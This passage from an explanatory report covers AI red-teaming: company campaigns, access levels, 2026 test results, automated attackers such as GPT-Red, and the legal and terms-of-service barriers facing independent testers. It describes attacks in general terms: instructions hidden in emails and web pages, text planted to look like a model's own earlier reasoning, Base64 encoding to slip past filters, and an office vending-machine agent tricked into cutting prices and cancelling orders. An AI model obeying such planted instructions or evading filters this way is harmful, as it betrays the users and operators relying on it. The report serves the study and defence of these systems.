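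Byrne's distinction between publishing a secret and showing it to someone in confidence seems the best answer to the companies' argument. Each extra reader makes a leak somewhat more likely, but a parliamentary committee is not a rival developer. The argument about less careful developers is also too broad, because it would let whichever company is ahead withhold the same facts from careful rivals too.

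Some tests can avoid the problem by technical means. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes how AVERI, an auditing organisation, tested Google's Gemini without seeing the model's weights or showing Google its prompts, so Google could not prepare for them. Both parties first approved the code that would run the test. The prompts and weights then entered a protected part of Google's hardware in encrypted form, and only AVERI could decrypt and grade the results. This method would not have helped METR, because much of its evidence came from interviews and internal records. The public did not learn the result either, because AVERI reported to Google in confidence and no safety score for Gemini was published.

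### Findings that rivals get for nothing

When testers publish a flaw, every company whose model has that flaw can learn from it. Suppose four companies sell chatbots that recommend the same wrong dose in Hausa. A test that finds the error costs $1 million, and knowing about it is worth $0.6 million to each company, or $2.4 million in total. But a company that pays for the test and lets the testers publish loses $0.4 million, while the others gain $0.6 million each, so every company would rather wait for another to pay.

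The company under test also takes the blame for a weakness that other companies' models may share. According to Anthropic, competitors' models could give the same help as the jailbroken Fable 5. Those competitors could learn from the episode, but only Anthropic had to withdraw its models.

Criminals can also use a published attack against rival models that are still vulnerable to it, so testers have good reason to warn other developers privately before they publish. The danger of misuse is a much weaker reason to withhold the finding about the Hausa dose, which is of little use to criminals but would help parents who use any of the four chatbots.

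### A game between two companies

These costs can lead companies to restrict testing even when they would all be better off testing openly. In this example, two rivals, Alpha and Beta, each decide whether to test openly or restrict testing. The payoffs below are invented, and Alpha's comes first in each pair.

| | Beta tests openly | Beta limits testing |
|---|---|---|
| Alpha tests openly | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
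| Alpha limits testing | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

If both test openly, they lose the same few weeks, so neither falls behind, and each learns from the other's findings. If only Alpha tests openly, Beta launches first and still learns from Alpha's findings.

Alpha does better by limiting its tests, whatever Beta does. If Beta tests openly, Alpha gets 4 by limiting its tests and 3 by testing openly. If Beta limits its tests, Alpha gets 2 by doing the same and 0 by testing openly. Beta faces the same choice, so both companies limit their tests and get 2 each, though they would get 3 each if both tested openly. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A promise to test openly would not solve it on its own, because each company would gain by breaking the promise whether or not the other kept it.

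Now suppose that buyers give any company that tests openly extra business worth *b*. If Beta tests openly, Alpha gets 3 + *b* from testing openly and 4 from limiting testing, so Alpha does better by testing openly when *b* is above 1. If Beta limits testing, Alpha gets *b* from testing openly and 2 from limiting it, so *b* must be above 2 for Alpha to do better by testing openly. If *b* is 2.5, each company therefore tests openly whatever its rival does.

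With a reward of 1.5, Alpha's best choice depends on what it expects Beta to do. If it expects Beta to be open, Alpha gets 4.5 by being open too and 4 by limiting testing. If it expects Beta to limit testing, Alpha gets 2 by doing the same and 1.5 by being open. The industry could therefore settle with both companies open or both limiting testing, and a visible commitment to openness by one could lead the other to follow.

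Buyers do not seem to reward AI companies much for disclosure. In one ranking of developers by how much they disclose, companies that sell mainly to other businesses scored above the average, which suggests that business customers ask for evidence. But five of the largest developers scored in the middle. Its compilers suspected that big companies want to avoid the bottom places and have little to gain from the top ones.

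A rule that penalises both companies for limiting tests can make open testing the better choice. If the penalty is 2.5 and sure to be applied, Alpha would get 1.5 instead of 4 by limiting its tests while Beta tests openly, and −0.5 instead of 2 when both limit them. Testing openly is then better in either case, so both companies do it, avoid the penalty and get 3 each, more than the 2 they got without the rule. A company can therefore sincerely ask for a rule while it continues to limit tests until the rule takes effect. If the authorities caught only one offender in four, the penalty would have to be 10 to deter as strongly. If the rule bound Alpha alone, Alpha would get 0 and Beta 4, so Alpha has good reason to oppose a law that doesn't bind its rivals.

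Companies also compete again with every new model, which gives them some chance of cooperating without a law. Suppose each company keeps testing open until the other limits it, then limits its own testing permanently. If Alpha limits testing first, it gains 1 at the present release and loses 1 at every later one. Alpha does at least as well by staying open if each release matters to it at least half as much as the one before. This cooperation fails if either company believes that the coming release will decide the race, or if neither can check what the other is really testing.

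The only company to allow tests would also give up less if it allowed them after release. Those tests don't delay a launch and expose few secrets, so a smaller reward from buyers could be enough to persuade it.

Leading companies have recently shown interest in common rules. In September 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for AI companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*). The Information's *Inside the AI Industry’s Behind-the-Scenes Push to Police Itself* reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had been discussing a shared standards body. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) traces the talks to a July essay in which Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a US-led body modelled on the one that oversees American stockbrokers.

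Companies caught in the dilemma would behave this way, but so might companies that simply wanted to write their own rules. The effect of any rule would depend heavily on its details. The body under discussion would test advanced models before deployment, but Alpha and Beta could both submit to its tests, face the same delay, and still forbid a Hausa-speaking nurse to test their chatbots and publish her findings.

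## How companies run internal and invited red teams

A company that forbids outsiders to test its chatbot independently can still invite some of them, such as a Hausa-speaking nurse, to test it on terms the company sets. It decides which version they see, what they look for and who reads their findings. The company's own employees can attack the model first, while its existence is still secret. Ahmad and colleagues note that employees' early observations help to identify where outsiders should look.

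### The steps of a campaign

OpenAI uses the word "campaign" for a red-teaming effort with a defined scope, and in November 2024 Ahmad and colleagues described how the company runs one. Models have changed a great deal since then, but any company that invites testers still has to make the same decisions.

Red-teaming begins with deciding which harms to look for. OpenAI's staff usually set the first priorities, because they have seen early test results and know what the model can probably do. For each area, they try to write down what could go wrong, who would suffer and who would cause it. OpenAI's sample questions on medicine include what the model can and can't do in healthcare, whether it has become over-confident and whether it invents more citations. These questions are broad enough to cover a wrong dose given in Hausa, but they give an English-speaking doctor no reason to test the model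 in another language.

OpenAI's testing priorities largely determine whom it invites. For GPT-4, it gave high priority to the natural sciences, cybersecurity and the danger of a model acting on its own or seeking power. For DALL-E 3, which makes pictures, it cared more about experience with misinformation and biased depictions of people. Testers can be individual experts, academic groups or specialist firms, and OpenAI also considers their languages, ages and countries.

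Next the company chooses a version of the model and prepares instructions for the testers. In an exploratory campaign, testers choose what to investigate. In a structured one, the company specifies the danger to test for, the kind of attacker to imitate and the format for reporting results. The interface also affects what testers find. A programming interface lets them send prompts automatically, while the ordinary chat window shows them what a customer would see. OpenAI has also built platforms that display several answers to one prompt side by side, so testers can see how much they vary.

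Each tester then records the prompt, the answer and the type of harm, rates how serious the harm is, and explains the rating. The nurse would submit her Hausa question and the chatbot's answer, rate the risk as high, and explain what that dose could do to a small child.

Afterwards OpenAI's staff compare the findings with the company's policies. If no policy covers a finding, they have to decide whether to write a new policy or change how the model should behave. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that testers and the company may disagree about what is acceptable. The company has the final say, so it can decide that something a tester considers dangerous is not a flaw.

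The last step is to turn findings into tests that a computer can repeat. After red-teamers discovered that GPT-4 could encode and decode text in formats such as Base64, which writes data as a string of letters and digits, OpenAI built tests in which GPT-4 encoded a text and another model tried to recover it. This ability is a risk because a filter that looks for dangerous words may not recognise them in code. For the Hausa flaw, staff could write several hundred questions with different medicines, ages and weights, ask a pharmacist for the correct doses, and run the set on every new version. Human campaigns are slow and expensive, so a company gets much more from one if it also checks later versions for the flaws that were found.

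### Four levels of access

Ahmad and colleagues distinguish four versions of a model that a company can give to red-teamers.

| Version | What testers can learn | What they can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Before release, without safeguards | What the model can do before the company restrains it | How the finished product behaves, and abilities that later training brings out |
| Before release, with some safeguards | Whether the model itself refuses harmful requests | Whether filters outside the model would stop a harmful answer |
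| Before release, with safeguards in and around the model | Whether refusals and filters work together | The monitoring and account bans of the live service |
| After release | How the complete product behaves | The chance to fix a flaw before customers meet it |

A model without safeguards is often not the most revealing version to test. Before its later training, a model is harder to use and less helpful, so a tester's failure to get dangerous instructions from it does not show that the finished model can't give them. If a nurse testing this version asks for a drug dose and gets a wrong answer, engineers learn of an error that the next round of training might correct anyway.

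Suppose instead that she tests a version with some safeguards, and it tells English-speaking parents to ask a pharmacist but gives Hausa-speaking parents a number. She has found that the model's training to be careful did not carry over from English to Hausa. If the filters are switched on, she can also see whether one of them catches the number. She would need to test the released product to learn whether the company's monitoring detects that parents keep receiving it.

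To judge a risk, a company needs to test a model both with and without its safeguards. Attacks on the complete product show how hard the safeguards are to bypass, and tests without them show how much damage an attacker could do after bypassing them. A jailbreak could be disastrous if the model can give expert help with pathogens, but only embarrassing if it can't give any useful help.

### The voice that GPT-4o copied

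GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, can listen to speech and answer aloud. In the fourth phase of testing, OpenAI had red-teamers talk with the model in real time through the voice mode in its iPhone app. OpenAI let them explore what the model could do, and also asked them to look for new risks and attack the safeguards while engineers were still improving them.

During the red-teaming of GPT-4o's speech, testers found that the model sometimes imitated the user's voice when it answered, without being asked to. Text-only models can't do this, so tests written for earlier models would not have looked for it. A tester who had only a list of forbidden topics might have heard the imitation but had no topic to report it under, since the words themselves could be harmless.

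The finding pointed to a risk of fraud, because a criminal could use a copied voice to impersonate someone. It was also a product fault, since GPT-4o was supposed to speak only in voices that OpenAI had chosen in advance. A test could therefore simply check whether the voice in the answer matched the chosen one. Ahmad and colleagues report that OpenAI used the red-teamers' data to build safeguards and automated tests that detect a mismatch.

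Because the red-teamers had many different voices and accents, OpenAI also used their recordings to check whether GPT-4o performed equally well, and refused harmful requests equally reliably, across speakers. Neither test would have found the next unexpected problem. For example, a check on the sound of the model's voice would not catch an answer that gives the wrong dose.

### What red teams did in 2026

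By 2026 the leading models were much more dangerous in expert hands, and OpenAI had come to rely on specialist firms to test them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes jailbreak testing by four private red-teaming organisations that had worked with the company on several earlier launches. They had grey-box access, meaning a partial view of the system's workings. Unlike customers, they could see which stage of the safeguards had blocked an attack, and could adjust their next attempt.

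OpenAI first checked whether a jailbreak made the model do something company policy forbids, then whether the model could still do the forbidden task well. The second check was needed because some attacks that get past the safeguards also degrade the model's output too much for it to be useful. The four organisations found no jailbreak that met both criteria.

OpenAI's own red-teamers did find new jailbreaks, which got Astra to help develop exploits, and the company added safeguards against them. They could read Astra's internal reasoning and the confidential rules its safeguards follow. They may also have counted milder failures than the outside firms did, so the difference in results doesn't prove that the firms missed anything, but it is a reason to treat a clean report from outside testers with caution.

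SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested Astra with its safeguards on. The system refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, compared with 66.2% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. It was also slightly less useful, allowing 95.3% of harmless requests, down from 99%.

Gray Swan, a company that makes red-teaming tools, tried 1,810 prompt injections from its own collection. An attacker with 15 attempts at each scenario would succeed in an estimated 8.5% of scenarios, down from 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If all scenarios were equally vulnerable and each attempt were independent, the attacker would succeed about 0.6% of the time with one attempt and about 45% of the time with 100. Some scenarios are surely harder than others, so the true figure for 100 attempts would be lower, but still much higher than for a single attempt.

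Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) gives company-wide figures for red-teaming. The company's internal red team carried out more than 100 operations in 2025, about one and a half times the previous year's number. Over the past year it also worked with ten outside firms with general red-teaming skills, and eight firms and government institutes that specialise in severe dangers such as biological, chemical and cyber weapons. Repeated testing led Microsoft to strengthen the safeguards on its image generators.

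Even at that pace, a red team attacks only a small part of what a large company makes. Between July 2025 and June 2026, Microsoft reviewed nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features before release. That would be roughly one red-team operation for every 25 reviews, although the two periods overlap only in part. Microsoft sensibly reserves its red team for new technologies and high-impact risks, but an ordinary health feature in a less common language could easily fall outside both categories.

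The time testers get varies widely. One critic of the companies estimated in 2024 that invited experts typically spent about ten hours each with a model. The METR employee who attacked Anthropic's monitoring system in March 2026 had three weeks. Ten hours may be enough for a paediatrician who already suspects that the model gives wrong doses in Hausa, but it is very little for someone who has to learn how a company's safeguards work before attacking them.

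### Microsoft's External Red Team Alliance

On 27 July 2026 Microsoft announced the External Red Team Alliance (EXTRA), a plan to bring in people from outside the company. Microsoft's *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming* acknowledges that finding many of the most serious flaws requires languages, regional knowledge or technical expertise that no single internal team can fully supply.

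As part of EXTRA, Microsoft gave unrestricted gifts to 18 university labs on six continents. Ram Shankar Siva Kumar, who heads Microsoft's AI red team, said the company did not want to steer the research towards particular products or results (Infosecurity Magazine, *Microsoft Launches Flurry of AI Security Initiatives to Combat AI-Enabled Threats*, 2026). The University of Washington received $25,000 for Emily Tseng's work (Pistorius, *Professor Emily Tseng's lab receives support through Microsoft's new AI safety initiative*, 2026), and NYU announced a gift of the same size to its Alignment Research Group (NYU, 2026). If all 18 labs received that amount, the total would be $450,000, which is a small sum for Microsoft, and each gift would be too small to pay an experienced researcher for a year.

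A gift from Microsoft is more valuable to a lab than the money alone, because it does not require a particular result and so leaves the lab free to study a problem the company would rather ignore. But the gift does not by itself give the lab access to an unreleased model.

EXTRA's other part is closer to an invited red team. Microsoft is building a network of specialists who will join its red-team operations and cover attacks, languages and cultures that its employees may not know. This could bring in the Hausa-speaking nurse, if someone at Microsoft realises that its red team doesn't cover Hausa. The announcement includes no terms for what the specialists may publish. The best measure of EXTRA's success will be a list of flaws that Microsoft's staff had missed, but EXTRA was only a few months old at the end of 2026, so that list will take longer to appear.

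### AI models as red-teamers

Companies increasingly use AI models to red-team other models. A model can try thousands of prompts in a day, far more than a person can, and use each response to improve the next attack. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes a model that the company trained for this purpose.

OpenAI trained GPT-Red against other language models that acted as defenders. GPT-Red hid instructions in text it controlled, such as an email, a banner on a web page or part of a file, and earned a reward whenever those instructions made a defender misbehave. The defenders earned rewards for resisting the attack and still finishing their user's task. As they improved, GPT-Red had to find stronger and more varied attacks.

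OpenAI then compared GPT-Red with human red-teamers on scenarios not used in its training. GPT-Red succeeded against an older model, GPT-5.1, in 84% of the scenarios, while the humans succeeded in 13%. GPT-Red also attacked an AI agent that was running a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulation, it got the real agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, order another item worth over $100 and offer it at the same price, and cancel a customer's order.

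The main purpose of these attacks is to train better defences. An early version of GPT-Red found a way to fool a model by planting text that looked like the model's own earlier reasoning. This trick worked on GPT-5.1 more than 95% of the time. After OpenAI used such attacks in training, it worked on GPT-5.6 Sol less than 10% of the time.

OpenAI spent more than 700,000 processor-hours, or about 80 years on a single chip, searching GPT-5.6 for universal jailbreaks, which work on many different forbidden requests without being adapted to each. For Astra, it reported 200,000 hours for one part of its automated search. The lower figure does not show that OpenAI tried less hard, because it excludes the computing used by the attacking models, and newer attackers need fewer attempts.

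A model trained against one attacker may have learned only that attacker's habits. To check for this, OpenAI used an attacking model that it had kept out of Astra's training to write half the prompts in its fixed jailbreak tests. Astra's results on OpenAI's own prompt-injection tests were close to perfect, with a 99.79% defence success rate against instructions hidden in outside material. Gray Swan's outside collection was harder and left more room for improvement, although the two tests count success differently.

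GPT-Red works best where a computer can check whether an attack succeeded, such as whether an agent lowered a price. Checking a drug dose given in Hausa requires knowing the right dose, so even if an automated attacker generated a million Hausa questions, the company would still need a pharmacist to check the answers.

Automation also gives the company more control over testing. OpenAI reasonably keeps GPT-Red internal because criminals would want to use it. But independent researchers can't use it either, which will probably widen the gap between what insiders and outsiders can find. OpenAI plans to keep using human and outside red-teamers alongside GPT-Red.

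### Who picks the questions and who may publish

A company's own staff choose the testers who are supposed to find the company's blind spots. If they leave out a relevant kind of tester, inviting more of the kinds they already chose does not fill the gap.

The choice of questions can change a test's result, even in a field that everyone agrees is important. On OpenAI's own test of severe biological requests, Astra responded safely 99.8% of the time. On SecureBio's test, it refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio had marked for refusal. The two figures are not directly comparable, because a model can answer safely without refusing and SecureBio may have a stricter standard for what should be refused. A reader could conclude from OpenAI's figure alone that the problem is almost solved, or from SecureBio's alone that about one dangerous request in six still gets through. OpenAI published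 both figures, which is much better than publishing only one.

Inviting the same testers repeatedly creates a conflict of interest. A firm that has tested several OpenAI models knows the safeguards well and wastes less time, but it has a commercial reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI. Ahmad and colleagues point out another conflict, since early access gives invited testers a head start in their own research or business. There is no evidence that any of the firms softened a finding. An AI company could reduce the temptation to do so by adding some new testers to each campaign.

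Confidentiality agreements (NDAs), like those OpenAI required in its paid network, also give the company control over the results, because testers can't reveal what they learned without permission. The company has good reasons to want some secrecy before release, since a tester could otherwise announce an unfinished product or publish a working jailbreak. But if the nurse's agreement has no end date and the company puts off fixing the Hausa dose, she can't warn parents even after the chatbot goes on sale.

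The public then learns what the company chooses to include in its system card. Ahmad and colleagues list details a developer might disclose, including which versions it tested, the testers' backgrounds and examples of findings that influenced its decisions. These details are helpful, but the company still selects the examples.

A confidentiality agreement could protect real secrets without letting the company block publication permanently if it covered ordinary findings only until the model's release, and jailbreaks only for a fixed period to allow repairs.

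### Old results and harm to testers

A red team's findings describe a product that may soon change. OpenAI published Astra's system card on 3 September 2026. On 22 September it corrected the health scores because it had set up that evaluation wrongly. A week later it added an appendix on "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra. An always-on agent can encounter many more hidden instructions than a chatbot that waits for a user's message, so good test results for one are only weak evidence that the other is safe.

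Companies can keep red-team results from going out of date as quickly by repeating old attacks on new versions of a model. OpenAI did this with Astra and found no significant return of earlier jailbreaks. This shows that known vulnerabilities have stayed fixed, but new features can introduce others, and finding those requires a new red-teaming campaign.

Red-teaming can also harm the people who do it. They have to think like abusers or terrorists and read the model's answers, which may contain graphic violence or hatred aimed at people like themselves. Ahmad and colleagues warn of psychological harm and lost productivity, especially for testers from marginalised groups, and recommend mental health support, fair pay and informed consent. A strict NDA can add to the harm if a distressed tester isn't sure what she may tell a friend or a counsellor. Automated attackers can reduce the amount people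 have to read, but someone still has to examine the answers that a machine can't classify.

### Security theatre and written promises

Feffer and Sinha raised the charge of "security theater" against red-teaming in 2024. At the time, a company could invite impressive experts and announce that it had red-teamed its model without explaining what would have counted as failure.

Some red-teaming practices have improved. In its account of Astra, OpenAI defines a serious jailbreak, compares the results with those of the previous model and includes an outside score that is far from perfect. Its testers also get more useful access than a chat window provides. A company would be unlikely to do these things if its red-teaming were only for show.

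Red-teaming measurements are still shaky. Microsoft reports that its researchers found significant flaws in common red-teaming metrics and in using one AI system to grade another. These flaws can lead to unreliable conclusions about safety. For instance, if the grader misses dangerous advice in Hausa, a company can report a falling rate of successful attacks even though the advice is as dangerous as before.

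Companies have also promised very little in writing. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) examined twelve AI companies' safety frameworks, which are their public policies on handling catastrophic risks. They used 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework scores 0% on a criterion it doesn't mention, 10% for a bare acknowledgement, 25% for partial treatment, 50% for moderate treatment and up to 100% for exemplary treatment. A commitment worded as "we will" scores higher than one worded as "we may".

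The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the process. Anthropic had the highest total at 34%, the average of its scores of 26%, 21%, 41% and 49% respectively. OpenAI followed with 33%, the median company scored 18% and Cohere came last with 8%. Scores on the commitments closest to outside red-teaming were mostly even lower.

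| Commitment in the framework | Best score among the twelve |
|---|---|
| Searching for unknown kinds of risk, for example by open-ended red-teaming | 10% |
| Having outsiders verify the safeguards against misuse | 25% (OpenAI and G42) |
| Having outsiders repeat the stress tests of safeguards | 50% (Anthropic) |
| Letting outside evaluators report without interference | 0% |

Open-ended red-teaming uncovered GPT-4o's imitation of its users, but no framework commits its company to look for similar unexpected behaviour. Amazon and G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, came closest by suggesting that red-teaming might reveal new risks.

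These scores measure only what companies promise in their frameworks. Stelling and colleagues gave Anthropic no credit for open-ended red-teaming it had described in 2022, because it hadn't committed in its framework to continue it. They also scored Anthropic's May 2025 policy, which the company replaced in February 2026. Several researchers checked each score, but the line between a partial and a moderate treatment is partly a matter of judgement. The researchers also disclose that their organisation, SaferAI, had helped G42 write its framework.

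A company may do more than it has promised. OpenAI brought in four outside organisations to test Astra, although its framework left such testing largely to its own discretion, and Anthropic agreed in October 2026 that METR could publish its own assessments. But Stelling and colleagues gave all twelve companies a score of zero on non-interference, so any of them could have withheld an invited tester's report without breaching the framework that was scored.

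## Testing without an invitation: terms of service, account bans and safe harbours

A tester who wants to publish her findings can use an ordinary account instead of accepting a company's invitation. The Hausa-speaking nurse would then sign no confidentiality agreement and choose her own questions, but she would first have to accept the company's terms of service. In their 2024 safe-harbour paper, Longpre and colleagues contrast chatbots, whose users usually have to log in and are the only ones who see the answers they get, with search engines, which need no account, and social networks, where many posts are public. The company can therefore end the nurse's research by closing her account.

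### How an ordinary test breaks the rules

An AI company's usage policy lists what users may not do with the model, and its terms of service make that list part of a contract, so a user who ignores it can lose their account or be sued. Much of the list covers the same harmful outputs that red-teamers try to produce.

The nurse could start testing Claude within Anthropic's rules by asking in Hausa, as any parent might, how much paracetamol to give a two-year-old. If a filter blocks the answer, she needs permission to reword the question to get past it, because Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, announced in October 2026 and in force from 12 November, bars users from deliberately bypassing guardrails "without prior authorization". She would also breach Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), which rule out most automated use of a consumer account, if she wrote a script to ask the question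 a thousand times and learn how often the dose is wrong. If Anthropic then bans her and she carries on from her sister's account, she breaks another rule.

Publishing could also breach the consumer terms, which prohibit conduct that Anthropic reasonably believes exposes it to "detriment of any type, including reputational harms". A court might well decide that this doesn't cover a truthful newspaper article about a wrong dose, but the nurse would need a lawyer to establish that.

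The terms heavily favour the company. If Anthropic believes that a researcher has broken them, it can close her account without notice and keep her subscription fee. She agrees not to oppose a court order against her for misusing the service, even if Anthropic proves no damage. If she breaches the contract, she must also cover Anthropic's losses and legal fees, while Anthropic caps its own liability to her at $100 or six months of fees, whichever is greater. Clauses like these are common in consumer contracts, and a company may never enforce them against a researcher, but they still give a cautious university lawyer reasons to advise against a study.

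OpenAI was blunter in its October 2025 *Usage policies*, which listed "unsolicited safety testing" among the forbidden uses, next to "circumventing our safeguards". The first phrase could also cover tests of other people's systems, but its position suggests that OpenAI meant its own models. OpenAI's help page *Why did I receive a warning about my account?* lists attempts to get around the company's safety filters as a common reason for a warning.

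A company can exempt research from its rules. In its 2026 update, Anthropic banned sustained and needless cruelty towards its models, but said the ban does not cover "model testing and research" (quoted in Goa, 2026, *Anthropic Bans Cruelty to Claude, Still Won’t Say What It Protects*). The jailbreaking rule has no such exception, so a researcher may insult Claude at length to see how it reacts but needs permission before trying to jailbreak it.

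### Seven companies in 2024

For their March 2024 paper, Longpre and 22 co-authors read seven companies' public policies. They recorded, among other things, whether each company protected good-faith testers, explained how it enforced its rules, told blocked users why and let them appeal.

| Company | Protection for testers | Explained its enforcement | Gave reasons | Allowed appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
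| OpenAI | Security research and some academic safety research | Yes | No | Yes |
| Google | None | No | In part | No |
| Anthropic | Security research only | Yes | No | No |
| Meta | Security research only | No | No | No |
| Cohere | Stress tests, if the tester reported harmful outputs at once | No | No | No |
| Inflection | None | No | In part | Yes |
| Midjourney | None | No | No | Yes |

Security research here means looking for ordinary software flaws, such as a way into another user's account. Anthropic and Meta promised not to sue researchers for this work, but the promise did not cover getting a model to produce hate speech. Even for security research the protection was weak, because both companies reserved "final and sole discretion" to decide who had acted in good faith, and therefore whether the promise applied.

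OpenAI came closest to offering a full safe harbour. It had added "academic model safety research" to its protections only that January, after seeing a draft of the paper, and the researchers still found the scope ambiguous. The change suggests that public criticism can lead a company to revise its legal terms quickly.

Longpre and colleagues knew of accounts that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended during public-interest research. Midjourney suspended accounts most often. One artist lost hundreds of dollars in fees because Midjourney kept suspending their account, and its bans on credit cards and email addresses made it hard to open another. Midjourney had also warned in its terms that if a user's copyright infringement cost it money, "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You".

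The paper shows that suspensions happened at four companies but not how frequent they were, and it describes OpenAI's enforcement as often lax. The researchers withheld details of most suspensions to protect the people involved, so outsiders can't check whether each ban was a mistake, a reasonable response to alarming requests or a reprisal. Their account of the effects on research came from informal conversations among themselves and their colleagues. They acknowledged that this sample left out people who had been too worried to start research, which would make the problem look smaller than it was. But people who campaign for a safe harbour are also more likely than most to have had trouble with a company.

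### Why a rare ban can still deter

Even lax enforcement can deter researchers more than fraudsters. In an invented example, a university lab does work worth $50,000 a year through one account, and a jailbreaking study carries a 5% risk of losing that account for a year. The expected loss is $2,500, which may be more than the study is worth to the lab. A fraudster with a $20 subscription and a 50% risk of a ban has an expected loss of $10.

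The researchers described several ways their colleagues adapted. Many waited for others to publish, then copied the methods that had gone unpunished. Some had reason to pick milder subjects, such as text attacks instead of offensive images. Others might show their results only to close contacts, which keeps a dangerous prompt away from criminals but also prevents the engineers and users who need to know about the flaw from learning of it.

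Much of the research moved to models that researchers could run themselves. Meta let people download the weights of Llama 2, so a researcher could attack a copy on her own computer without risking an account ban. That made Llama convenient to test, but a nurse who found a wrong dose in Llama's Hausa answers would have learned little about the chatbot that parents in Kano use.

Independent testers still found important flaws in deployed models. Longpre and colleagues list dozens of studies, including one conducted without an invitation in 2023 that jailbroke GPT-4 by writing to it in languages with little training data. An English-speaking red team can easily miss this sort of gap.

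### Asking for permission first

Some companies run researcher access programmes, which let scientists apply for free credits or deeper access. In 2024 OpenAI had such a programme and Anthropic had a limited one. They help researchers who can't pay for thousands of queries. But a researcher whose application gets no reply must either keep waiting or test without approval and risk a ban.

According to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*, by January 2026 OpenAI had a network of selected outside red-teamers, some of whom worked as little as five to ten hours a year. Researchers could also apply to study safety and misuse. Anthropic now has programmes in cybersecurity and the life sciences that adjust safeguards for approved users whose legitimate work sets off the filters, such as a biologist studying a virus. A nurse checking paracetamol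 doses does not need weaker filters and would benefit more from written permission to test the existing ones.

### Two American laws

Researchers are more likely to be banned than taken to court, but two US laws make them worry about court too. The first, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, lets a company sue someone who enters a computer without authorisation or exceeds the access allowed. If the terms forbid jailbreaking, a company could argue that a jailbreaker has exceeded that access. This argument has been harder to make since *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), in which the Supreme Court held that people who may use a computer do not break this law merely by putting information they can already access to a forbidden use. How the law applies to someone who tricks a language model remains unclear.

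The same Act carries criminal penalties. In 2022 the Department of Justice announced that prosecutors should not charge people for good-faith security research. Ilona Cohen, the chief legal officer of HackerOne, which runs bug bounties for others, told CyberScoop that this policy "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research". The policy clearly covers a researcher looking for a stolen password, but it may not cover one looking for racial bias or a wrong dose, because neither is a security flaw in the usual sense.

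The second law, Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, prohibits getting around technical locks that control access to copyrighted works, such as the encryption on a film. This law had already affected security researchers, because examining a program can require breaking a lock on its code. AI researchers feared that a company might claim that its filters were such locks too.

The US Copyright Office considers exemptions from Section 1201 every three years. In 2023 a petitioner asked for one that would let researchers investigate bias in generative AI. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a government agency that advises on these requests, supported an exemption for AI research. Shira Perlmutter, who headed the Copyright Office, recommended against it in October 2024. Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout* reports that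 she agreed trustworthy AI mattered, but found that the researchers' problems came from companies' control of their platforms, not from Section 1201. She thought Congress or another agency might be better placed to help.

The refusal was less of a defeat than it sounds. According to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office*, the Office also made clear that common AI research techniques do not by themselves violate Section 1201. Researchers therefore don't need an exemption for those techniques alone. Suzy Wilson of the Copyright Office told reporters that the proposed research "simply is not within the scope of 1201", as quoted in IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024). Perlmutter also seems right about the practical problem, since a company could still have closed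 a researcher's account if she had granted the exemption.

### The two promises

Longpre and colleagues asked companies to voluntarily promise researchers a legal safe harbour, which would protect them from lawsuits, and a technical safe harbour, which would protect them from account bans. They backed the request with an open letter. Both safe harbours would cover research into any behaviour that the usage policy forbids, including tests for hate speech or bad medical advice as well as searches for software flaws.

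| What the company promises | What it would do for the nurse |
|---|---|
| **Legal:** to make no copyright claim for getting around its technical protections | She could test a filter without fear of Section 1201 |
| **Legal:** to treat the research as authorised under computer-access laws | The company could not call her test hacking |
| **Legal:** to waive the terms that forbid the research, for that purpose only | A request for a forbidden answer would not breach her contract |
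| **Legal:** to make her good faith known if someone else sues | She would have the company's word in her defence |
| **Technical:** not to limit research because it harms the company's interests | An embarrassing subject would be no ground for refusal |
| **Technical:** to offer an access programme with independent and timely review | Someone outside the company could approve her plan |
| **Technical:** to offer a transparent appeal against a restriction | She could challenge a ban |
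| **Technical:** to restore accounts penalised for good-faith research | She could finish the study |

In return, researchers would test only the systems the company had listed, avoid disrupting them and report flaws promptly. If researchers came across someone else's private data, they would have to stop, report it and delete their copies. They would also keep the details of a flaw confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days.

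The 90-day delay comes from computer security, where publishing a flaw early helps attackers exploit it before the company has fixed it. That reasoning applies to jailbreaks but not to a model that tells users the wrong dose of a medicine, so a safe harbour that covers all kinds of flaws should set a much shorter delay for those that injure ordinary users.

The researchers' most important condition was that the company should not be the sole judge of good faith. In a court dispute, the researcher would have to show that she had followed the published rules. The technical promise was weaker than the legal one, because the company would commit only to "all reasonable efforts" not to penalise researchers.

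### Attackers who pose as researchers

One objection to safe harbours is that criminals would claim to be researchers. Anyone caught asking for nerve gas recipes could say they were testing the safeguards, and a company that had promised not to ban testers might hesitate to ban them.

There is a good answer for the legal promise, because its protection depends on what a person did, which a court can examine afterwards. Someone who extracted a recipe, told nobody and sold it would have broken the rules on reporting and harm, so the company could still sue. An impostor who reported the flaw promptly, told no one else and hurt no one would have done what a researcher does.

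Judging a tester's conduct afterwards works less well for account bans. A company can't take back dangerous instructions that someone has already read, and monitoring staff may have only minutes to decide whether to ban an account. Longpre and colleagues accepted that telling researchers from attackers was the hard part of a technical safe harbour, and they proposed two solutions.

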